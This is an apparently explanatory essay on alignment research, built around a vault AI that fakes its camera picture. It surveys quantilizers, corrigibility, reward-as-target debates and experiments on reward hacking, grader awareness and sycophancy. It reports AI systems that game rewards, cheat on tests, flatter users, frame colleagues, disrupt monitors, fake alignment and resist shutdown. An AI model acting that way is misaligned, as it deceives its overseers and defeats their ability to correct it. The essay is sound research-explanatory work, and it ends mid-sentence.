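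The SmartVault's AI is designed to pursue its learned score, but other trained AIs may not pursue theirs at all. RLHF uses a score to change a model's behaviour, but the finished model needn't use that score or aim to raise it. *Take Goodhart Seriously* gives three reasons to expect that a trained model almost never maximises its training objective exactly: the model can represent only some ways of behaving, it learns from a limited sample of situations, and training stops before finding the best version.

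That paper doesn't treat this as reassuring, because a gap between the training objective and the model's behaviour is another way for the model to differ from what people wanted. Scoring below the maximum protects the diamond only if the AI scores lower because it avoids faking the picture. An AI that faked the picture clumsily and so scored 0.95 instead of 1 would also have failed to maximise its objective.

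Jenner and Treutlein acknowledge that things might turn out well because training probably won't produce an agent that optimises its reward. Their argument is therefore strongest for systems like the SmartVault's AI, which search through plans for the one with the highest learned score. For a model that was only trained with such a score, the argument depends on what goals the model acquired during training.

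## The view that limits and correction can replace exact values

An AI with somewhat wrong values may still do little harm if it doesn't push them to extremes, or if it lets people correct it. Researchers who take this view expect a learned judge to contain errors like the ten fakes in the vault, so they want an AI that seldom acts on such errors or that helps people find them.

### Picking at random from the best plans

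Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a limit of this kind in *Quantilizers*, a 2016 workshop paper. A maximiser carries out the highest-scoring plan it can find. Taylor's *quantilizer* starts with a range of ordinary plans, perhaps ones that people would use, and weights each by how likely people are to use it. It keeps the best-scoring fraction, q, and picks one of those plans at random, using the same weights. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's work, describes the result as a compromise between a human and a maximiser.

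*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) includes an example of how this can help. A language model gives one of three answers to a question, and the reward model slightly overrates the worst answer.

| Answer | How often the model gives it | True quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Fair | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Trick | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

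On its own, the model gives answers with an average quality of 0.74. A maximiser always gives the trick answer, so its average is 0.4. A quantilizer that picks from the top half gives the good answer 96% of the time and the trick answer 4% of the time, for an average of 0.88.

A quantilizer makes any plan at most 1/q times as likely as it ordinarily is. Here q was 0.5, so the trick answer became only twice as common. The harm can't grow by more than the same factor:

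expected harm ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of ordinary behaviour.

Picking from the top 10% therefore does at most 10 times the expected harm of ordinary behaviour, and picking from the top 1% at most 100 times. The bound covers even kinds of harm nobody thought of, as long as ordinary behaviour rarely causes them. It doesn't protect benefits the score leaves out. A human guard might notice a fire next door and call for help, but an AI that picks only the best plans for protecting the diamond might never do so.

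Taylor also proved, as *Explained simply quantilizers* describes, that if developers know only that ordinary behaviour does little expected harm, no method with an equally strong guarantee can achieve a higher score than a quantilizer. Any method that made one plan more than 1/q times as likely as it is under ordinary behaviour would break the guarantee if that plan caused all the harm.

### The limit applied to the vault

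Suppose the vault's million plans, including the ten fakes with perfect scores, are all equally ordinary. Suppose also that the judge again scores the honest plans correctly, and that their true values are spread evenly between 0 and 0.98.

| The AI picks from | Number of plans | Chance of a faked picture | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| all plans | 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.49 |
| the top 10% | 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.93 |
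| the top 1% | 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.97 |
| the top 0.01% | 100 | 10% | 0.88 |
| the top 0.001% | 10 | 100% | 0 |

The AI can do almost as well as the best honest plan while rarely faking the picture. But the right fraction depends on how bad a fake is. If each fake subtracted 1,000 points, picking from the top 1% would lose a whole point on average, more than a safe diamond is worth. Picking from the top 10% would then be better, with an average of 0.83 points. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems facing agents that are part of the world they act on, lists how to estimate the expected error and how to choose an acceptable risk as open questions.

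*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applies the same idea to an AI whose reward signal is wrong in some situations, a problem similar to the faked camera. The AI first tries every situation, then picks at random among those where the observed reward reaches some threshold. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, 1,000 situations show a reward of at least 0.9, and no more than 10 of those are corrupt. The AI then has at least a 99% chance of picking one that is not corrupt, so its average true reward is at least 0.99 × 0.9, or about 0.89.

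This kind of limit works only if honest ways of scoring well greatly outnumber corrupt ones. In the vault, a threshold of 0.99 would leave only fakes. Trying everything first is also a poor idea when a single trial can lose the diamond.

### What the limit costs

*Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that whatever makes a quantilizer more powerful than the behaviour it starts from also makes it more dangerous. An AI that picks from the top 1% of plans is at most 100 times more likely to choose any given plan, which limits breakthroughs as well as disasters. If one ordinary plan in a billion would cure a certain disease, the AI will find a cure at most once in 10 million attempts. The method also takes a lot of computing, since the AI has to consider about 100 plans for each one it picks from the top 1%, and about 10,000 for the top 0.01%.

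The guarantee also depends on the quality of the ordinary plans. Developers could get these by asking a language model trained on human writing how a good and capable person would do the task. But the model might describe someone who only thinks they are good or, rarely, imitate a deceptive AI posing as a human expert. If one plan in 1,000 faked the picture, instead of one in 100,000, a plan picked from the top 1% would fake it 10% of the time.

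MIRI's summary also notes that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. An AI with a 0.1% chance of faking the picture each day has a 31% chance of doing so within a year. The problem is worse if the AI chooses its actions one at a time. If it picks each of ten actions from the top tenth, the whole sequence can be up to 10 billion times as likely as usual. A guard might have a good reason to dim a light, open a panel or unplug a cable, but would hardly ever do all three in the order that fakes the picture. Choosing whole plans avoids this, but developers then need to know what an ordinary plan looks like over months or years.

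### How hard an AI would push

These drawbacks could be avoided if advanced AI systems didn't pursue their goals to extremes anyway. Carlsmith doubts that they must. He considers it a large, unproven assumption that nearly all sophisticated agents will act as if they were maximising a utility function. An AI might care about following certain rules, such as not lying, and not only about results. It might also get most of what it wants from few resources. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* proposes paying AI systems so that they have something to lose by rebelling, and an AI that wanted few resources would be cheaper to satisfy.

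Carlsmith also worries that the usual example of an AI that wants paperclips makes values look more fragile than they are, because paperclips are far from anything people value. He suggests imagining an AI that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest but has slightly wrong ideas of all three. For example, it might count polite exaggeration as honest and tell a cook that a decent soup is wonderful. It is much less clear how hard such an AI would have to pursue its ideas before it behaved very differently from one with the right ideas. Carlsmith still thinks the case for fragility needs some degree of extreme optimisation, but he leaves open how much.

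A modest goal doesn't by itself make an AI safe. An AI that wanted only a few trillion paperclips could still come into conflict with people who would shut it down before it finished. It might also build a maximiser to do the job. A quantilizer, which picks at random from the better ordinary plans, is less likely to do that, because few ordinary plans involve building a maximiser.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their 2025 book that the strange motives AI systems pick up in training make them deadly. Carlsmith replies in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that an AI with strange motives might still follow instructions and refuse to seize power or otherwise go rogue. He argues that developers need an AI that behaves this way, not one whose long-term goals people would be happy to see pursued extremely hard. He is most hopeful about AI systems of intermediate ability, which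 could help make their successors safe.

### An AI that helps to repair itself

Following instructions includes accepting correction. Researchers call an AI *corrigible* if it lets people change it, including its values. Astral Codex Ten's *Why Worry About Incorrigible Claude?* argues that this matters because developers train an AI in stages, first to predict text, then to answer questions, then to do office work, which may leave it with a jumble of goals that they need to fix.

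In *Corrigibility* (2017), Christiano uses the word more broadly, to describe an AI that also keeps people informed, helps them find out whether they built the right AI, and leaves them in control. He claims that such an AI needs only roughly the right values, because it will help people correct the remaining errors.

Errors in an AI's goals usually persist. If developers wanted an AI to make staples and it came to want paperclips, it would build successors that also wanted paperclips. But an AI that wants whatever its developers want, and has only a rough idea of what that is, can still tell that they would like its idea to be more accurate. It therefore has a reason to accept their corrections and to build successors that understand them better. Christiano calls this a "broad basin of attraction", because AI systems with a wide range of initial errors would all move towards an acceptable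 result.

Suppose each round of correction removes a fifth of the error in an AI's values, and each new version adds 1 point of error. An AI that starts 30 points off will be about 8 points off after ten rounds and will eventually settle at 5, as will one that starts 10 points off. But an AI that resists correction will gain 1 point of error with every version.

Christiano thinks the necessary starting point is easy to reach, because even a crude model of people can predict that they want an AI to turn off when they press the off switch and don't want it to lie to them. More capable systems should make these predictions better. He also argues that recognising that a plan misleads someone is easier than inventing the plan, so an AI clever enough to fool the vault's owner with a recording should be able to predict that the owner would object.

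He doesn't think it is enough for an AI to accept correction only because doing so serves long-term goals it shares with people. If its goals differed even slightly from theirs, it would gain by resisting correction, and so it would work against them.

### Objections to correctability

An AI would probably learn to be correctable from the judgements of people, who can be fooled about correctability as they can about anything else. No instrument measures how correctable an AI is, partly because people can't directly observe the motive behind an action. The vault's AI might learn that the owner objects to being misled, or only that the owner objects when they notice they have been misled.

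Christiano grants that his argument mostly concerns situations like those in training, and that a learned willingness to accept correction can fail elsewhere. He thinks the most plausible remedy is *adversarial training*, in which developers look for cases that make the AI fail and train it on them. Four years later he co-wrote the SmartVault report, where the hardest cases are those in which people can't see the failure.

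A critic of the basin argument imagined an AI that helps its supervisor and also grows fond of someone else. It decides to keep helping unless the supervisor tries to hurt that person. The supervisor has no such plan, so the AI's behaviour stays the same and nobody notices that it is no longer fully correctable. The critic admitted that this was a made-up story about a humanlike AI, but thought the original argument also depended on such a story. Another reader answered that a correctable AI would work with people to find and remove exceptions like this one.

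Hidden exceptions could make the earlier calculation wrong. If people can't detect half of the error that each new version adds, and the AI doesn't report it, correction doesn't remove that half. After 20 versions the AI has 10 points of hidden error, and the total grows with each new version.

Correctability can also conflict with an AI's other goals. An AI that wants to protect the diamond has a reason to stop its owner from switching it off, because it can't stop thieves while it is off. In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in October 2025, MIRI researcher Max Harms said that even good values would give an AI reasons to resist people, and that developers should therefore make correctability its only goal. Such an AI would have no morals of its own, so much would depend on who gave it orders. Harms calls his proposal extremely dangerous and would rather slow AI development down. He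 also said that almost nobody had tested it in experiments.

*The limits of corrigibility* argues that, outside a few simple cases such as an off switch, an AI can't be strongly correctable without working out what people value. For example, an AI that plans a city's transport for the next fifty years has to choose which of thousands of consequences to mention to officials, and that choice may determine which plan they approve. To tell whether it is informing or manipulating them, it needs some idea of what they would care about. It could ask them, but it would then have to choose the questions. Carlsmith's January 2026 essay *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* makes the related point that AI systems will face philosophical questions that humans can't answer for them, so it matters that they think about those questions in a humanlike way.

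This weakens the claim that correctability can replace exact values, but doesn't refute it. An AI needs to know much less about people to avoid obvious deception than to design their ideal future.

### Whether errors show in time

Limits and correction both rely on people learning from mistakes while they can still fix them. A reader of Jenner and Treutlein's reply to Grace was hopeful about this, arguing that the ability an AI would need to take over the world keeps rising because people get better at controlling AI systems and can use some of them to keep others in check. One of the pair answered that AI would probably improve much faster than people's ability to deal with it, so a lot depends on how well AI systems can help supervise each other.

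Developers do notice some errors early. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that too much training can make a model wordy, rigid or sycophantic, meaning that it tells users what they want to hear. Users soon complain about wordy answers, and developers can respond by training the model less. Developers may take longer to notice sycophancy, since the people who rate the answers may enjoy it.

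Developers may also learn little about future systems from fixing the errors of today's. *Embedded Agency* describes four forms of Goodhart's law, which tend to appear in turn as optimisation gets stronger. At first, the options that score highest on a proxy do so partly by luck. Then an AI may raise a proxy that accompanies the goal without causing it, like someone who carries an umbrella to make it rain. Next, the link between the proxy and the goal may break down in extreme cases. Finally, an intelligent agent may manipulate the proxy on purpose. Developers who have dealt with the first two forms have little evidence about how well their methods will work against the last.

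Harms thinks correction fails where it matters most. Engineers can redesign an aeroplane after it crashes, but nobody would be left to redesign an AI that had killed everyone. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith addresses the same difficulty, that developers can't safely test how an AI behaves when it has a real chance to do enormous damage. He proposes that they first make sure the AI follows instructions where mistakes are harmless and isn't faking good behaviour to mislead them. They could then study how its behaviour carries over to dangerous situations. He thinks current ideas for preventing the faking could easily fail.

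A faked picture is harder to learn from than a crash, because it hides the evidence that anything went wrong. Suppose a company uses the same AI in thousands of vaults and, after each robbery, has a one-in-twenty chance of opening the vault to check. If the AI fakes the picture every time, the company will lose 20 diamonds on average by the time it finds the first fake. If a limit on the AI reduces fakes to one robbery in 1,000, the company will still lose 20 diamonds to fakes on average by the time it finds one, but over about 20,000 robberies.

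The limit gives the company more time but no better evidence. To find out sooner, it would have to open more vaults or get a more reliable signal than the picture. A company with thousands of diamonds can afford to lose 20 and then correct the AI, but checking afterwards doesn't help a company that the first fake would ruin.

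## Does an AI come to want what its training rewarded?

The SmartVault's AI searches for high marks, but an AI that was only trained with them may end up wanting something else. Suppose three such AIs train in a building where nobody can tamper with the camera, and all three earn excellent marks.

| What the AI came to want | In training | In a vault where faking is easy |
|---|---|---|
| Good marks | It guards the diamond | It fakes the picture if that scores higher |
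| A safe diamond | It guards the diamond | It guards the diamond |
| Locked doors | It guards the diamond by locking the doors | It keeps the doors locked, even during a fire |

If training produces an AI that wants high scores, every fake that the reward model overrates is a threat, as Jenner and Treutlein fear. If it produces an AI that wants the diamond to be safe, the reward model's errors may hardly matter. An AI that wants locked doors is closer to Yudkowsky's worry, because training could produce it even with a perfect reward model.

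### What a reward does to a network

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued in a 2022 essay that training an AI with rewards usually won't make it want reward. In the training methods he considers, a reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, so they become more likely in similar situations. Those computations needn't involve any thought of reward.

In his example, a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's network is processing rubbish and bins at the time, so each press strengthens its tendency to deal with those. If the robot later learns about the button, it has no habit of pressing it. It may even have a reason to avoid the button, because if it got into the habit of pressing it, it would stop tidying.

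Turner calls an AI a *reward optimiser* if it reliably prefers getting a reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without getting a reward. One argument is that training must produce such an AI because it selects for high reward. Turner answers that evolution selected for spreading genes, yet spreading their genes isn't most people's main goal. Selecting for reward also selects for anything that always accompanies it. If a robot earns its reward only by reaching the one red object in the room, training favours wanting red objects as much as wanting reward.

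Some theorems guarantee that a learner will end up with the highest-reward behaviour, but only if it explores very thoroughly. People who explored that thoroughly would all become addicted to the most rewarding drug in the world, but most people avoid this by never trying it.

The argument doesn't cover the SmartVault's AI, and Turner suspects that a lot depends on how much searching an AI does while it runs. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted on LessWrong, notes that the pseudonymous writer Gwern disagreed with him more broadly, arguing that many reinforcement-learning methods produce AIs that aim at reward. Humans are also an awkward case for Turner, who admits that most people would rather have the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza than eat the pizza without the pleasure.

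In a later essay, Turner withdrew part of his argument. He had assumed that an AI would form its main goals before it knew what a reward was. But a language model reads about rewards and cheating AIs before anyone starts rewarding it, so it may already have thoughts about reward that training could strengthen. He still predicts that ordinary training won't produce a reward optimiser. As evidence, he cites an Anthropic experiment in which a model changed its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

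Even if Turner is right, an AI can fake the picture without caring about marks. If it happens to play an old recording during training and gets a good mark, the reward will strengthen whatever led it to do so, just as it would strengthen whatever led it to lock the door. Turner accepts that AIs often find unintended ways to score well, and says his argument was never about that. His argument is therefore a reason to think the diamond is safe only if training seldom rewards a fake.

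### Growing an AI that wants diamonds

Turner's other essay of 2022, *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, tells a story about how simple training methods might produce an AI that values diamonds. The AI makes diamonds rather than guarding one. Turner chose diamonds because they are much simpler than human values. He counts the training as a success if the AI makes a great many diamonds, even if it kills everyone, as it does in his story.

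The AI first learns from a large body of data and by imitating people, some of whom walk towards diamonds, so it has a concept of a diamond before the rewards begin. Developers then reward it for approaching diamonds and penalise it for approaching a sapphire, five chairs or a shiny white object that isn't a diamond. Turner expects this to create a tendency to approach whatever the AI recognises as a diamond, so nobody has to define a diamond precisely.

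The researcher John Wentworth objected that people make systematic mistakes when they give rewards, and that an AI can learn the pattern of those mistakes. Suppose the raters can't tell glass replicas from diamonds. Approaching diamonds and approaching what raters take for diamonds earn the same reward until a replica appears. If each replica makes the second tendency 1% stronger relative to the first, and these gains compound, its relative strength will be 2.7 times its starting value after 100 replicas and about 21,000 times after 1,000. If the gains only add up, it will be 11 times its starting value after 1,000.

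Wentworth suggested that such advantages grow exponentially, though he said his objection didn't depend on it. Turner saw no reason to prefer that assumption to slower growth. He also pointed out that his method needs good rewards only in situations that come up in training, while a search like the SmartVault's needs a judge that doesn't overrate any plan the AI can imagine. This is an advantage of Turner's method, but a smaller one if convincing fakes turn up in training.

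In the next part of the story, the tasks get harder, and the AI has to solve mazes or win chess games to reach a diamond. Each kind of task strengthens the skills it requires, but all of them strengthen the AI's pursuit of diamonds. Developers also offer gambles. For example, the AI may choose between two diamonds for certain and an even chance of five. Developers penalize the first choice and reward the second, which yields 2.5 diamonds on average, so the AI learns to go for more diamonds.

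Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, doubts that the goal would survive this stage. He argues that tasks that require thinking also reward goals related to thinking, such as understanding the world or using memory well. The AI might also acquire a taste for glittering things, cut stones or being near diamonds. Turner replied that the AI could have these tastes as well as the one its developers wanted. He agreed that the main goal might not form properly, but considered this a research problem that fairly simple methods could plausibly solve.

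A reader of *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* questioned whether early lessons would shape later ones in a very large network. The story needs them to, so that training builds on the AI's first crude interest in diamonds. But each update to a very large network makes only a small change, and might strengthen every tendency that fits the reward instead of the one that formed first. The reader added that developers usually train larger networks on more data, which might restore the influence of early lessons. Turner answered that an AI is rewarded only for things it tries, so its existing habits influence which rewards it receives.

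Finally, the AI becomes clever enough to understand its own training. It foresees that some changes to its network would lead to fewer diamonds, and it avoids them. Turner thinks an AI that wants real diamonds would also refuse to trick its own diamond detector, because the trick would produce no diamonds. Similarly, someone who wants to spend time with friends doesn't look for a way to be falsely convinced that they are there.

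Soares thinks the story is most likely to fail here, because the AI's goals would conflict and the outcome would depend on how it resolved them. People who couldn't bring themselves to kill a hundred thousand others one at a time might still drop a nuclear bomb. On reflection, they could decide to care more about distant strangers or less about the people in front of them. An AI with many half-formed tastes would face many such choices, and it might not settle them in favor of diamonds. Turner lists a related problem as unsolved. An AI that wants to be near diamonds may think it is a robot, then discover that it is a program running on many servers.

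The story gives the vault's owner some reason to hope that an AI could value the diamond itself, but no reason to expect the AI to be honest. Turner's AI refuses to fool itself, but it is willing to fool people, and it hides its plans until it is strong enough to take over.

Turner also thinks that having many separate desires makes values less fragile. Someone who shared all your values, except that they objected to other people drinking coffee, would be a nuisance but not a mortal enemy. Wentworth replied that wanting coffee is a desire about what one drinks, not about what the whole world should be like, and that removing only boredom from human values would still ruin the future. Grace's case is stronger if AI systems end up with many modest desires like the one for coffee, but not much stronger if one of their desires is to fill the universe with something.

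### Right in training, wrong elsewhere

Researchers call it *inner misalignment* when a trained AI pursues a different goal from the one its training rewarded. In *goal misgeneralisation*, an AI remains capable in a new situation but pursues a goal that only happened to match the intended one during training.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known example from 2022. Researchers rewarded an AI for collecting a coin in a video game, and the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The AI learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin. Developers who watched it play these levels would have seen nothing wrong, but an AI with this habit will run past a coin placed elsewhere.

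The reward in this game was accurate, since the AI got it for collecting the coin, which is what people wanted. But the AI wasn't pursuing its reward. The guarantee that a uniformly small error does little harm would therefore not have helped, because it applies to the goal an AI pursues. The example supports Yudkowsky's view that training can miss its target even when developers specify the target well. However, the training levels gave the AI no reason to distinguish the coin from the right-hand wall. Moving the coin around during training would have made running right a less successful habit.

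Varied training helps less if an AI understands that it is in training. It might then behave well in every level because it expects developers to change its goal if it doesn't. Researchers call this *deceptive alignment*. Grace accepts that in this case an AI's values could be almost anything, since good behaviour no longer reveals much about them.

### What a model learns from cheating

If reward strengthens whatever preceded it, rewarding a trick might also strengthen other tendencies. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that language models that learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to misbehave in unrelated tests. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026), Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, repeat that experiment with publicly available models.

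In both experiments, researchers first taught the model some ways to cheat, either by describing them in its instructions or by training it on invented articles and blog posts about them. One way was to end a program early with a signal that falsely indicates success. The researchers then trained the model on programming tasks, rewarding it for passing automatic tests whether or not its program worked. Afterwards, they tested its behaviour in situations unrelated to programming tests, such as one where it could frame a colleague.

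Golechha and colleagues used two Olmo models and two of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models. When the instructions described the tricks but told the models not to use them, all four learned to cheat under most training settings. When the models knew about the tricks only from about 70,000 invented documents, only the two Olmo models learned to cheat. The table gives the Olmo models' rates of misconduct in this second setup, with two training runs for each model.

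| Model and run | Average over all tests | Framing a colleague | Disrupting a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller Olmo, run 1 | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| Smaller Olmo, run 2 | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| Larger Olmo, run 1 | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
| Larger Olmo, run 2 | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

Most of the increase comes from a single test. Golechha and colleagues also trained models on the same tasks with the tricks disabled, to find out how much of the increase was due to cheating. The larger Olmo model misbehaved significantly more after learning to cheat than after training without the tricks. The result for the smaller one was less clear, because it came to misbehave slightly more even without learning to cheat.

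Reading about cheating may explain some of the effect. The invented documents alone made the larger Olmo and the larger GPT-OSS model misbehave more, before either had practised any programming. MacDiarmid and colleagues had found no increase at that stage. In a version that combined the documents with the instructions, the larger GPT-OSS model misbehaved less after learning to cheat than it had before.

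These results give Yudkowsky's side moderate support. A flaw in the reward for one kind of task can change how a model behaves elsewhere. But the effect spread unevenly, and on average even the worst model behaved acceptably in most cases. The results don't show that the models had adopted a single new goal that they would pursue everywhere.

MacDiarmid and colleagues also found that the misconduct spread less when they told the model during training that cheating was allowed, even though the model still cheated and was still rewarded for it. One explanation is that a model rewarded for a forbidden trick also learns to break rules, while a model with permission learns only the trick. Similarly, bluffing at poker doesn't turn people into liars, because the rules allow it. If so, what a model learns depends on what an act means to it as well as on the reward, which fits Turner's account better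 than the idea that models simply learn to want reward.

In the British replication, Golechha and colleagues trained the smaller Olmo model six times with different instructions about cheating. It learned to cheat every time, soonest when they asked it to and latest when they asked it not to. The effect on other misconduct was unclear, and in a reply to a reader they agreed that low rates and wide margins of error made it hard to draw conclusions.

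### Whether models think about their graders

Turner's original argument would be weaker if models thought about rewards while earning them. Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya examined whether they do in a March 2026 post for OpenAI, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*. They studied versions of the company's o3 model saved at different points in training that aimed only to make it more capable, before any safety training. The model writes out its reasoning before it answers, so they could look for remarks about how someone might grade or monitor it.

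Such remarks became more common as training went on. The share of good-conduct tests in which the model said it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this training included no such tests. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the trend, since remarks about oversight also increased in a test where the length of the reasoning hardly changed. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, a related post, concludes that models from about late 2024 could already discover strategies for gaming their training by the time alignment training began. This counts against Turner's assumption that an AI's main goals form first.

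But the model didn't turn generally malicious. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found no sign of a villainous character, and the model didn't misbehave in two of the tests that MacDiarmid and colleagues had used. Successful cheating in training also remained rare. Thinking about a grader can be innocent, as when a student wonders what an examiner means by a question. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a post on LessWrong, questions whether the published examples show what Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they do.

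Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo Research, tested whether a model's beliefs about its grader affect what it does. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents. In the first copy's documents, graders reward a compact way of writing loops in Python, while OpenAI's leadership prefers the ordinary way. The second copy's documents reverse these preferences. The *grader gap* is the percentage of programs in which the first copy uses the compact form minus the percentage for the second, so rates of 80% and 30% would give a gap of 50 points. A model that ignored both the graders and the leadership would have a gap of about zero, and one that sided with the leadership would have a negative gap.

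The researchers trained these beliefs into the model instead of stating them in a prompt. The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), explains that a capable model might recognise such a prompt as a test and respond to being tested.

The o3 model sided with the grader more as its training progressed. The gap stayed fairly close to zero when the documents set other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, against each other. To check their method, Højmark and colleagues measured a version of GPT-OSS that other researchers had trained to cheat. Its grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

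The same thing happened with honesty. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then finds that it can't finish the task without it. Whether a late version of o3 kept its promise depended heavily on whether it believed that graders reward honesty or finished tasks. This belief made little difference to whether an early version kept its promise. In another example, a user asked a late version for a random odd number, and the model answered 4 because a stray note suggested that a grader would reward even numbers.

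Højmark and colleagues' result is the best evidence so far that Jenner and Treutlein's argument applies to trained models as well as to systems that search for high scores. A model that does what it thinks the grader rewards may exploit the grader's errors even though nobody designed it to. The result is also evidence against Turner's 2022 view, but it doesn't refute his current prediction. He would count a model as a reward optimiser only if it chose reward over the task in more than 70% of varied cases and tried to influence the reward itself, which Højmark and colleagues didn't test. Their method also doesn't distinguish a model that values approval from one that seeks approval to protect some other goal.

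The versions of o3 in the study had received no safety training, so released models may differ. A LessWrong discussion of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* quotes a more reassuring result from Anthropic. Anthropic's researchers weakened the internal signals of grader awareness in one of their models and mostly saw changes in style and presentation, with no severe rise in bad behaviour. This suggests the model's good conduct didn't depend much on thinking about a grader, at least in the situations they tried.

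Safety training can also make the question harder to answer. Schoen and Nitishinskaya describe a test in which o3 could falsify a safety log to avoid a penalty. Between the late version they studied and the released model, the misconduct rate fell from 95.2% to 0.7%, and the rate of reasoning about oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. The model may have learned to value honesty for its own sake, or it may have learned what graders wanted and stopped mentioning the graders.

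## Do trained systems learn to look good instead of being good?

A model can know what its graders reward without doing harm, until it uses that knowledge to get a good mark for bad work. AI systems have received such marks since at least 2017, first in small experiments and later in products, in tests of the most capable models, and during an attack on another company.

### Experiments before 2025

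The result of one early experiment closely resembled the vault's faked picture. In OpenAI's 2017 *Learning from human preferences*, researchers trained simulated robots on people's judgements of which behaviour looked right. They wanted one robot hand to grasp a ball, but it learned to place itself between the camera and the ball so that it only appeared to be holding it. The researchers solved this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made the hand's true position easier to see.

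Training rewarded any movement that looked like a grasp, so the hand could learn to fake one without understanding cameras or people. The researchers could fix the problem because they noticed the grasps were fake.

Gao and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), measured what happens as a language model is optimised more strongly against a proxy. They needed a true score for comparison, so they used one reward model, the "gold standard", in place of human judges. They trained other reward models on its labels, optimised a language model against those proxies, and scored the results with the gold standard. The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

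The curves they fitted use d, the square root of the KL divergence between the trained model and the original. For reinforcement learning,

gain in gold score = d × (α − β log d),

and for best-of-N sampling,

gain in gold score = d × (α − β d).

Here α describes how much the proxy helps at first, and β how quickly it begins to mislead. Both depend on the size of the proxy and on how much data it learned from. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, reinforcement learning gains 1 point by a KL divergence of 1, and the gain peaks at about 1.4 points when the divergence is about 7. The gain falls back to zero at a divergence of 55, and beyond that the model is worse than before training.

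Whatever the constants are, the first formula implies that reinforcement learning loses its whole gain once the divergence is about 7.4 times what it was at the peak. For best-of-N, the gain is gone at 4 times, but the divergence grows only with the logarithm of N. If quality peaks at the best of 100 answers, some of the gain would last until about the best of 5 million. Value fell much faster in the vault, where an AI that compared 100,000 plans instead of 100 lost more than half of it. The proxies in this experiment apparently had errors spread over many answers, few of which were perfect fakes.

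Gao and colleagues also tested a penalty on KL divergence. The penalty raised the model's proxy score at a given distance from the original, but did not improve its gold score at that distance.

Leaving out the reward model doesn't remove the problem either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines methods that train a language model directly on comparisons between answers. The first formula fitted these methods too, with half the error of a quadratic curve, when GPT-4's preferences were used as a stand-in for true quality. Correcting for the models' tendency to write longer answers didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) adds that such studies usually take the proxy as given and don't examine how far a model can safely move for a particular amount of preference data.

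Both experiments used a model's judgments in place of the truth, so neither could reveal mistakes that people make. Wen and colleagues tested human judges in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They chose questions about long texts and programming problems because a computer can check the answers to both. They hired people through universities and the freelance site Upwork, and gave them a few minutes to judge each answer from a model before and after RLHF.

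RLHF made the model better at convincing the judges but no better at the tasks. To test whether its mistakes had become harder to catch, Wen and colleagues looked only at problems that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programming problems.

Nobody had tried to train the model to mislead. People with an afternoon to check each answer would presumably have caught more of the mistakes, but people who use a chatbot to save time seldom spend that long checking.

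### A flattering update to ChatGPT

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing the update three days later.

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed an excessive focus on short-term feedback. A fuller explanation, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, describes a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considered this signal useful in itself, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but said that together with other changes it had weakened the influence of the main reward signal.

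A useful signal can have this effect if it is given too much weight. Suppose a candid answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If user ratings count a quarter as much as the main signal, the candid answer scores higher overall, 9.25 to 8.25. If they count three-quarters as much, the flattering answer scores higher, 12.75 to 11.75. The result changes when the weight passes one half, even though neither signal has become less accurate.

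The episode is partly encouraging for people who rely on correction, because OpenAI reversed the mistake within days. But OpenAI had an advantage over the vault's owner, because many users could recognise the flattery. A model that flattered people only slightly, or only about things they couldn't check, might have stayed in use much longer.

### Models that cheat on their tests

By 2026, cheating had begun to interfere with measuring what AI systems can do. In June, METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The test has more than 100 programming tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure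 it*.

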